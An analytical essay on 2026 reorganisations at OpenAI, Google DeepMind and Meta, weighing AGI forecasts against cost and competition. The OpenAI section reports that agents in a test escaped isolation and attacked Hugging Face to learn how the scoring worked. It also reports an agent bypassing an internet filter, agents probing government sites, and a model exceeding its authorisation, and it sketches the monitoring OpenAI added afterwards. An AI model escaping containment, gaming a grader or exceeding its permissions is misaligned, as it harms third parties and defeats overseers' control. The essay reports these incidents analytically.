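In March 2026 Altman told staff in a memo that he would stop directly overseeing the safety and security teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". Safety moved under research, and security moved under the company's scaling organisation. Altman also renamed the product organisation AGI Deployment and wrote that "things are moving faster than many of us expected", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The new name fits a belief that AGI was close, but a name is easy to change, and the new reporting lines for safety and security could simply reflect Altman's need for time to raise money.

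Altman also closed Sora, the company's video app. Employees had complained that it used too much computing power while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and Google. Closing it cost OpenAI a planned $1 billion investment from Disney, which was less than 1% of what OpenAI raised that month.

Brockman gave a technical reason for the cuts in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that the debate over text models was settled and that they were "going to go to AGI". He also said OpenAI lacked the computing power for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The shortage of chips, made worse by competition, meant OpenAI had to give something up, and Brockman's belief about AGI helps to explain why it chose video rather than text.

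Fidji Simo, the head of AGI Deployment, had told staff not to be "distracted by side quests". In April she took medical leave, and Brockman took over her product teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, the same reshuffle moved the chief operating officer to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that these changes came ahead of a possible share sale.

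Brockman's role then became official, and he combined the product teams. In a memo quoted in The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, he wrote that this would help OpenAI focus on the "agentic future" and "win across both consumer and enterprise". He was predicting where the technology would go and trying to beat competitors there, so we can't tell from the memo how much each motive mattered. The company also wanted a simpler range of products before selling shares.

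In July, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, put safety under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen attributed the change to a coordination problem. OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had less time between releases, so safety staff had to be involved earlier. Chen justified the change by a pace he could already see, without relying on a forecast of AGI.

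The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI went further at the end of July and disbanded the Preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023 to track risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told The Next Web that separate research leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

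In both accounts, separate leaders handle each risk, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still form a team. Spreading the work out puts risk assessors next to the engineers who can act on their warnings, but it may also leave nobody below Jain with a full picture of the dangers. The Next Web's article describes the change as streamlining before the share sale.

Money and competition explain the departures in August much better than forecasts do. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left while Brockman was building a leadership team he hoped would overtake Anthropic among business customers. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* reports that he told the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that her time was ending after only eight months.

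### The robotics team

A belief about AI more clearly affected the robotics team, which OpenAI disbanded in November. The robotics researchers joined Chen's main research team, and the applied and hardware staff joined Brockman's organisation. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers began the year planning to build on models such as Sora, which had to learn something about the physical world to make realistic videos. They then found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly for some tasks. OpenAI said the change would speed up its work on robots, and Altman still aimed to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

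This was mainly a response to something the models could already do, combined with a bet that they would get better. OpenAI had made a similar bet in 2020, when it closed its robotics team partly because it saw a more efficient route to AGI. It built a new robotics team in 2024. Its leaders can therefore change their minds about the route to AGI without changing their forecast of when it will arrive.

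Cost is also a plausible explanation. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was preparing for a possible share sale in early 2027. It had already closed Sora to save computing power, which may have weakened the robotics team's original plan before anyone connected Astra to a robot. Under this much financial pressure, OpenAI would probably have cut or merged several projects whatever it thought about AGI. As in the 2025 restructuring, the forecast was at most an indirect cause, through the cost of computing power.

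### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. The attack began in a cybersecurity test that should have isolated them. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The attack did not cause Chen's merger of safety and research, which was already in the news on 10 July.

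OpenAI discovered what had happened on 20 July and temporarily shut down the service that ran code during training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra in early September.

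OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the breach, it had focused on the training runs and internal uses it thought most dangerous. Afterwards, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

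The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it covers. OpenAI had also pledged 20% to Superalignment, but that was a share of all the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, OpenAI found the chips for monitoring within weeks of the breach, while Superalignment's staff spent ten months asking for the computing power they had been promised.

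### What the restrictions did to training

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It moved Astra into more secure research environments, and over the next week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Other models' use rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

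OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had switched to other models, and concluded that chips freed by a restriction will go to other research. A pause on one model can therefore reduce the danger from that model without slowing the company much. The restrictions in late July had a larger effect, because OpenAI changed the environment that all of its reinforcement learning used, and total use fell sharply.

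OpenAI had decided in advance which abilities would be dangerous and tested for them. It imposed the August restrictions when the tests suggested that Astra might have those abilities, although Astra had not attacked anyone. This was a successful use of prediction, and it didn't require anyone to guess what year such a model would arrive. The breach may have made OpenAI stricter, since the company cited both the attack and the evidence about Astra in explaining why it was slowing down.

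OpenAI again paused some work on its most capable models in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

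### Whether incidents moved OpenAI more than predictions

Incidents changed how OpenAI used its computing power faster than any prediction had. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". The delays support his claim to some extent, because they cost OpenAI money and slowed it down while Anthropic was competing for the same customers. But OpenAI had just attacked another company, so it also had to worry about lawsuits and regulators. A second attack would have threatened its plan to sell shares, so leaders who cared only about the sale might also have paused.

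The incidents had much less effect on who ran what. OpenAI stopped training runs, tightened its security and delayed a product, but these are procedural changes that a company can reverse without reorganising. The one reported reorganisation of safety staff soon after the breach split up the Preparedness team's work, which isn't an obvious response to a breach. Most of the year's management changes had started in March, well before the attack, and fit the need for money, the rivalry with Anthropic and Simo's illness.

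Predictions had more influence over what OpenAI tried to build. The company concentrated on text models because its leaders believed they would lead to AGI, and it organised its research around building an automated researcher. These choices also made incidents more likely, because AI agents that do research have to run code, use tools and work on long tasks with little supervision.

Superalignment's founders had predicted in 2023 that people would struggle to supervise more capable systems. No one can know whether the team would have prevented the breach if it had received its 20%. The failure was partly in how the test was isolated, which was not the team's job. But the team had planned to train misaligned models on purpose, which might have given OpenAI some earlier practice at catching them.

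## Google DeepMind: the 2023 merger and the 2026 change of leadership

The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, used the prospect of AGI to argue for more independence from Google, whereas OpenAI's founders used it to argue for turning a charity into a company. DeepMind's founders failed, and Google has since tied the laboratory more closely to the rest of the company. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its head and told his staff that AGI was near.

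### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, when many people still thought of it as science fiction. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes him stalling mid-sentence before he could say the word at a conference beside San Francisco Bay that August. Google paid around $650 million for the company, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. Langley's *How Google CEO Sundar Pichai Shook Up His Leadership Team* (2024) reports that Hassabis and Google's co-founder Larry Page agreed at the time that DeepMind would keep trying to build AGI.

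9to5Google, relaying Hodson's reporting, says the two companies also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It barred Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board members' names were secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them.

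The founders could want this contract whatever their timeline, since it applied whether AGI took five years or fifty. Google's agreement to it is weak evidence of what its executives believed, because a buyer who thought AGI was a fantasy would see no loss in giving up control of it.

DeepMind's managers then spent years asking for a separate legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups among their proposals. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. An ethics board made up mostly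 of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Ten people told Reuters in 2025 that Hassabis and his co-founders had tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference. Founders who sell a company often want such independence, and that would explain a spinout. It explains the non-profit form less well, because a non-profit can't normally pay profits to its founders. The expectation of AGI explains that proposal better. Google had good reasons to refuse regardless of what it expected from AGI, because it was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted products in return.

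### The 2023 merger

Besides DeepMind, Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had co-founded in California in 2011. The two worked separately until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red", as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. On 20 April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Brain and DeepMind into one unit, Google DeepMind.

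Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Hassabis would become chief executive of the new unit. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of the most important AI projects, starting with a series of models that could handle several kinds of input. James Manyika, another executive, took over the rest of Google Research. Hassabis (2023) added in his own memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran, would lead a new board overseeing the unit's research.

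Pichai wrote that progress in AI was faster than ever and that one team with Google's computing power would speed it up further. Hassabis wrote that AI "and ultimately AGI" could bring one of the greatest transformations in history, and that the merged unit could "get to that future faster". He also wanted simpler decision-making. Neither mentioned ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

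The timing supports Alba and Love's account. Hassabis had been talking about AGI since 2010, but Google kept its laboratories separate for nine years after buying DeepMind, then combined them within five months of ChatGPT's release. Hassabis's memo gave no date for AGI and did not indicate that he had recently moved his forecast earlier. Even if he believed everything he wrote, the memo is a fairly clear example of citing a forecast to justify a change that a competitor had made urgent.

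The merger gave Hassabis much more authority but much less independence. According to internal data cited by Langley, he had about 2,600 employees by May 2024, but DeepMind had dropped some projects that seemed too academic or had no clear route to a product. In April 2024 Pichai moved more of the teams that built models into the unit, along with the group responsible for developing AI safely. Hassabis had demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator that year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*. That failure, rather than a forecast, may therefore have added to his authority.

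After the merger, the researchers stayed on two continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*.

### The announcement of 5 August 2026

Three years later Pichai changed the leadership again. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind, including its Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. He is a senior vice-president and reports to Pichai, so the unit no longer has its own chief executive. A spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports.

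Pichai and Hassabis gave different reasons for the change of leadership in their memos, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand". He wanted to hand over daily operations so that he had "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai also wrote about shaping the future of AGI, but first he told staff that Google had "to accelerate all this work" and stay at the frontier. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a third memo, from Kavukcuoglu, whose main concern was delivering the next Gemini models "as we progress toward AGI".

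### Discovery Loop

Dean left Google the same day, after 27 years, to run a new company, Discovery Loop. He co-founded it with three other well-known Google researchers and engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company plans to automate machine learning research first and then move into fields such as hardware design, according to reporter.gr's *Η Google αναδιοργανώνει την ηγεσία της στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. News Anyway's *Alphabet tumbles 6% amid DeepMind leadership shake-up as Hassabis steps back* (2026) reports that the company aims to raise $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion.

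Dean chose to form a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that outside a public company, he and his colleagues could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar and Google had refused, but it agreed to be a founding investor in Dean's company and to supply computing power, perhaps because he could leave without its agreement.

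A company that sets out to automate AI research is betting that AI will soon be good enough to do it, but that forecast doesn't explain why Dean had to leave Google to make the bet. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had been pushing the company to put more resources into recursive self-improvement, according to *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based on interviews with seven people. A simpler explanation is that Dean had lost influence at Google. The Information reported talk inside the company that he had become less central to Gemini.

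### A laboratory that had fallen behind

Alphabet did not tell Cai what had prompted the changes or why they all came at once. Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee, who described a laboratory in trouble. Google had presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to release it in June. It missed that date, then another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August. Nolan counts three missed deadlines.

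Three of the engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chatbots while competitors worked on agents that write software. Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025, but by August 2026 Google's best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

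People were leaving too. In a single week in June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some colleagues wanted shares in companies about to go public, and that others were tired of being behind or exhausted by 60-hour weeks. In May, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, some London staff had also begun trying to form a union to get a say in how Google used their work.

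The engineers also thought that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Kavukcuoglu had moved there within the previous year or so, and The Straits Times reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who led an important coding project, had too. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds with "a huge reorg" when something underperforms badly. Reuters then learned that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had announced at a staff meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

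Google disputed much of this. A spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting to Mountain View, and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London, where the company had just unveiled a new office. The spokesperson accepted that Google needed to get better at coding and agents. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

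The denial is not fully convincing. Hassabis kept his office in London, but Kavukcuoglu, who has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, works in California.

### Who had been running the laboratory

Hassabis had already stopped managing Gemini by the time of the announcement, although the engineers' account seems to imply that Google removed him because Gemini was failing. The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the unit day to day, and concluded that the announcement didn't mean much. Five sources told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year. Hassabis himself wrote in his memo that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "as they have been for a while".

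Google seems unlikely to have made the change to punish someone for the delays, since it promoted the man who had been in charge. The engineers' account is more plausible if Google blamed the way it made decisions. Reuters' sources said that disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had left too few resources for coding. After 5 August only one of those leaders remained, and he answered directly to Pichai. Managers in Google's cloud business also expected him to settle their arguments with DeepMind over scarce AI chips. These are ordinary reasons to put one person in charge, and they would apply whether or not Google expected AGI.

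Hassabis also seems to have wanted a different job. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. These people may well be his friends, but Albergotti, who interviewed him in June, also found him uninterested in discussing Google's consumer products.

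### What the memos can show

The memos are good evidence of how Google wanted people to understand the change, but much weaker evidence of why it happened. Pichai and Hassabis wrote them after making the decision, for employees who were already worried, and published them on a day when Alphabet's shares fell about 4%. The closeness of AGI is also a more flattering reason to give for leaving a job than boredom or a late product.

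Still, Hassabis may have been sincere. He has said the same kind of thing for 16 years, and he put it in writing under his own name. His giving up control of the laboratory is weaker evidence of conviction than it would normally be, because he had already handed over most of the work. It is also unclear from the memos when he came to think that AGI was close, or what he means by close. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "long been discussing" the new role, which suggests that no sudden change in the forecast prompted it.

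The forecast also does not clearly favour this change. Someone who thinks AGI is close, and that the next steps are critical, has an obvious reason to stay in charge of one of the few laboratories that might build it. Hassabis's choice makes more sense if he thinks the outcome now depends mainly on governments, other companies and how society adapts, since a chair has more time for these than a chief executive. But he also said he would spend more time on drug discovery, which he could have wanted to do at any time.

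Neither memo mentions the ethics board that was supposed to control DeepMind's AGI. If Google's leaders thought AGI was close enough to reorganise for, one would expect them to say who would decide what to do with it. In practice, the new reporting line means Kavukcuoglu would decide and Pichai could overrule him.

The forecast therefore probably helped Hassabis choose his next job, or at least explain his choice, but competition better explains what Google did with his previous job.

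### Gemini 4 and the months since

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, as United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). On 30 September, eight weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over, the company announced Gemini 4 Argon. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google restricted access to the model at first.

Gemini 4 was the flagship that Google had failed to deliver all summer, but little of the credit for it belongs to the new arrangement. Google said it had begun training the model before the reorganisation, and Hassabis praised it in his farewell memo. Kavukcuoglu was already in charge of Gemini, so he would probably have released the same model under his old title. The next flagship will be a fairer test of the new arrangement, because he will have planned it without Dean, Vinyals or Shazeer.

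The reorganisation may have had more effect on research unrelated to Gemini. Three of Reuters' sources said people working under some of the departing leaders had had unusual freedom to pursue such projects. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their teams, and some worried that commercial work would take over. DeepMind had already given up some academic projects after the 2023 merger, when Hassabis was still in charge.

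## Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, rebuilt its AI organisation after one of its own products disappointed, whereas Google had merged its laboratories after a rival's product surprised it. On 30 June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put all of the company's work on large AI models into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A year later, after a second and much larger reorganisation that he had based on AI agents, he told them that agents were improving more slowly than he had expected.

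### Llama 4

Meta opened a research laboratory, now called Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), in 2013, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as its first director. By 2025 LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, and separate teams built the company's Llama language models and the products that used them.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it performed worse than expected, and critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but Meta did not. A Meta executive later told the newsletter Big Technology that this public disappointment changed Zuckerberg's view of AI from "one of our bets" to "foundational to the entire company".

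*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Zuckerberg gave a similar account. Shortly after the release, he called Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang advised him to rely on a few exceptional people and to be willing to start from scratch.

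Zuckerberg announced the division as the start of "a new era for humanity", but later said on a podcast that it began with a model he was unhappy with. Executives often give more flattering reasons in hindsight, so the fact that his later account is less flattering makes Llama 4 a more credible explanation.

### The June 2025 memo

In his memo, Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of the whole division as Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, would lead AI products and applied research. The division combined FAIR, the Llama teams and the product teams with a new laboratory for the next generation of models. Zuckerberg also listed 11 researchers and engineers he had recruited, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

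Zuckerberg gave no date for superintelligence and didn't define it. Fortune defined it as AI that performs beyond human level at most cognitive tasks, which is close to the usual meaning of AGI. A month later, Fortune (2025) used a much stricter definition, AI that vastly surpasses people in virtually every field. Zuckerberg was more specific about Meta's own models, which he wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

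Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, for a 49% non-voting stake, to bring in Wang. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) notes that the money went to Scale AI and its shareholders, not to Wang as pay. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI.

Sam Altman, who had an interest in making his rival look desperate, claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Even if all 11 recruits had received that much, the total would have been $1.1 billion, or about 1.5% of Meta's capital spending that year. Zuckerberg also argued that researchers' pay was small compared with the investment in data centres, according to The Information.

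Such spending suggests that Zuckerberg was serious about AI, but it is weaker evidence that he believed in superintelligence, because better models can also help Meta sell advertising. When Wang reorganised the division that August, analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors cared mainly about products that would keep people on Meta's apps and sell more adverts.

The forecast also helped with recruitment. Fortune (2025) observed that AI companies increasingly used the pursuit of superintelligence to attract talent. Few of OpenAI's best researchers would have moved to Meta to work on advertising, however well it paid them. Meta's offers then pushed OpenAI and Microsoft to compete for the same people, so a vague forecast affected the industry even if its author only half believed it.

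### Four groups and 600 job cuts

In August 2025, less than two months after creating the division, Meta split it into four groups:

- TBD Lab, led by Wang, builds the large language models.
- FAIR does longer-term research.
- Products and Applied Research, led by Friedman, puts the models into consumer products.
- MSL Infra, led by Aparna Ramani, runs the computing infrastructure.

In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, which had roughly 3,000 employees. Zuckerberg had not announced a later date for superintelligence. The cuts were consistent with Wang's advice in April, before he joined Meta, that a small team of very good people would do better than a large one. By October 2026 the core group building the models had fewer than 200 members, according to Exame.

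Zuckerberg had planned to improve the old models while the new laboratory worked on their successors. In his June memo, he promised Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but by January 2026 Meta had released neither and was counting on Wang's group.

### LeCun's disagreement and departure

LeCun thought this group was taking the wrong approach, because he doubts that larger language models will ever reach human-level intelligence. He favours "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use this to plan. If he is right, Meta was about to spend tens of billions of dollars on a technology that could not do what Zuckerberg had promised.

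Some researchers Zuckerberg approached hesitated, partly because his plans seemed to conflict with the views of his own chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Zuckerberg then put FAIR under Wang, who had never worked directly on training an AI model, as Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026) notes. LeCun left on 20 November 2025 and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris the next month.

Llama 4's failure can't fully explain why FAIR lost its position, because other teams were responsible for Llama by then. It would be a much better reason to give those teams new managers. Zuckerberg's belief that language models were the way to superintelligence explains why he gave authority over research to someone who would build them. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a company struggling to catch up often gives less attention to long-term research, as Google DeepMind did after its merger.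 LeCun had not run FAIR since 2018, so he had less formal authority to lose than his reputation suggests.

LeCun lost the argument before anyone had shown that his forecast was wrong. Zuckerberg had the power to decide, and his memo praised Meta's company structure for letting it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness". LeCun has since raised $1.03 billion to test his forecast, so some investors evidently thought the question was still open.

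### The plan for an "AI native" company

In January 2026 Zuckerberg and his senior executives planned to reorganise the rest of Meta around AI agents. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) describes the plan for Reuters, based on internal documents and more than 20 interviews. Agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller human teams would supervise the agents. Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%. One human-resources executive expected layoffs to at least match the cuts of around 25% that Meta had made three years earlier.

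Meta planned two waves, in May and November. It later confirmed this timetable and the 60% figure for some teams, but said the scenarios included moving people to other work and that it never intended to lay off 60% of its entire workforce.

In March Meta set up a division called Applied AI with around 6,500 engineers and product managers, many of whom had little say in the move, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Development 'Hasn't Accelerated' Despite Billions Invested* (2026). On 20 May the company laid off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people. Reuters reported that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 employees to AI-focused teams.

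At a staff meeting on 2 July, Zuckerberg said that in January and February executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to a Reuters report based on a recording (*Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, The Straits Times, 2026). His "top people" had also worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. But he said that over at least the previous four months, agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", and the bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He now expected larger benefits within three to six months.

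This forecast was much easier to check than the one in his 2025 memo. Saying that superintelligence is "in sight" sets no deadline, but executives who schedule layoffs for May and November need agents that can do the work by about then.

METR's tests showed agents completing much longer tasks that spring, so Zuckerberg's statement doesn't prove that agents in general had stalled. Meta may have run into the gap Naam found at OpenAI and Google, where agents did far worse on ordinary work than on tests. Slow progress on agents was also a convenient excuse for a badly managed reorganisation. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the launch of Applied AI "atrocious", and more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against software that recorded their clicks and keystrokes to train AI. Zuckerberg did accept some of the blame, saying executives had misjudged the timing and that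 the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been.

### What Meta reversed

Zuckerberg had cancelled planning for the November wave on the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs. By then, internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the expected productivity gains, which *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) treats as the main problem. But the open revolt among employees, or some investors' questions about what Meta's spending had achieved, could also have persuaded him.

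Meta also let some people leave Applied AI after they objected to being transferred there. RTTNews' *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) reports that in September Meta asked for volunteers in the division to become managers again. The layoffs had hit managers especially hard, and Meta had moved other managers into jobs without staff to manage. This reversal may have had little to do with forecasts, since a new division of 7,000 people needs managers regardless of how capable its software is.

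Meta kept most of the reorganisation, as Zuckerberg had cancelled only the changes it had not yet made. The company did not reverse the May layoffs or close Applied AI, and it continued with up to $145 billion of capital spending for the year.

Cost is a rival explanation for the layoffs, because Meta wanted to free up money for data centres. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 8,000 jobs cost $500,000 a year. Meta would save $4 billion, less than 3% of $145 billion. Cutting a quarter of the workforce, about 20,000 people, would save $10 billion, or roughly 7%. These savings would not have paid for the data centres, though they matter more to annual profits than the percentages suggest, because companies spread the cost of a data centre over several years.

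Zuckerberg had also wanted a flatter company since at least 2023, which he called Meta's "Year of Efficiency". In July 2025 one of his vice-presidents was already testing teams of two or three engineers and a designer using AI tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Explored Upto 60 Per Cent Team Cuts In AI Overhaul* (2026). Meta would therefore probably have cut managers and tried smaller teams without a forecast about agents. The forecast better explains why executives considered such deep cuts and planned to make them within a single year.

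### Muse and the argument over slowing down

At the end of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. According to Exame, the first models under Wang lagged behind those of rivals.

Results improved in the autumn. On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an agent for personal tasks, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October the company released Muse Wonder, the laboratory's first model that Meta considered to be at the frontier, and Meta's shares rose. Fifteen months earlier, Zuckerberg had set the goal of reaching the frontier in about a year.

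In mid-September, between these two launches, as the industry debated slowing down, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may well have been less worried about moving too fast because he had just seen agents fall short of his expectations. He also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because Meta's best model was a few weeks from release.

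Zuckerberg did not publicly doubt superintelligence despite his disappointment with agents. In July interviews, he argued that the question was who would control it, not whether it would arrive, according to Techstrong TV's *Zuckerberg's Superintelligence Pitch, the DevOps AI Reckoning, and Cloud Native's Quiet Comeback*. The two positions are compatible because four disappointing months for agents need not change what happens over ten years.

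Wang went much further on 22 November, writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and describing the remaining gaps as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path". He added that Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory to devote most of its computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. This would reduce the danger Wang described. It would also suit Meta, which had billions of customers but had been trying for more than a year to catch up with its rivals' best models.

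The division's recent record on safety staff casts some doubt on Wang's statement that he was proud of making safety a top focus at Meta. In June 2026 it hired the team behind Virtue AI, a start-up that tests and secures AI systems, then parted with the founders and their colleagues about four months later. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

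### Forecasts or results

Product results explain the timing of the 2025 reorganisation better than forecasts do. Zuckerberg started looking for a new leader within weeks of Llama 4's release, and nothing he wrote that summer suggests he had recently changed his forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. The forecast did influence what he built and whom he trusted to build it, most clearly in the choice of Wang's approach over LeCun's.

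In 2026, executives forecast that agents would improve quickly, then moved thousands of people to prepare. They dropped the second wave as the results disappointed them. These decisions are stronger evidence that they believed what they were saying than anything in the 2025 memo, but staff also revolted, so it is impossible to tell how much the results alone would have changed.

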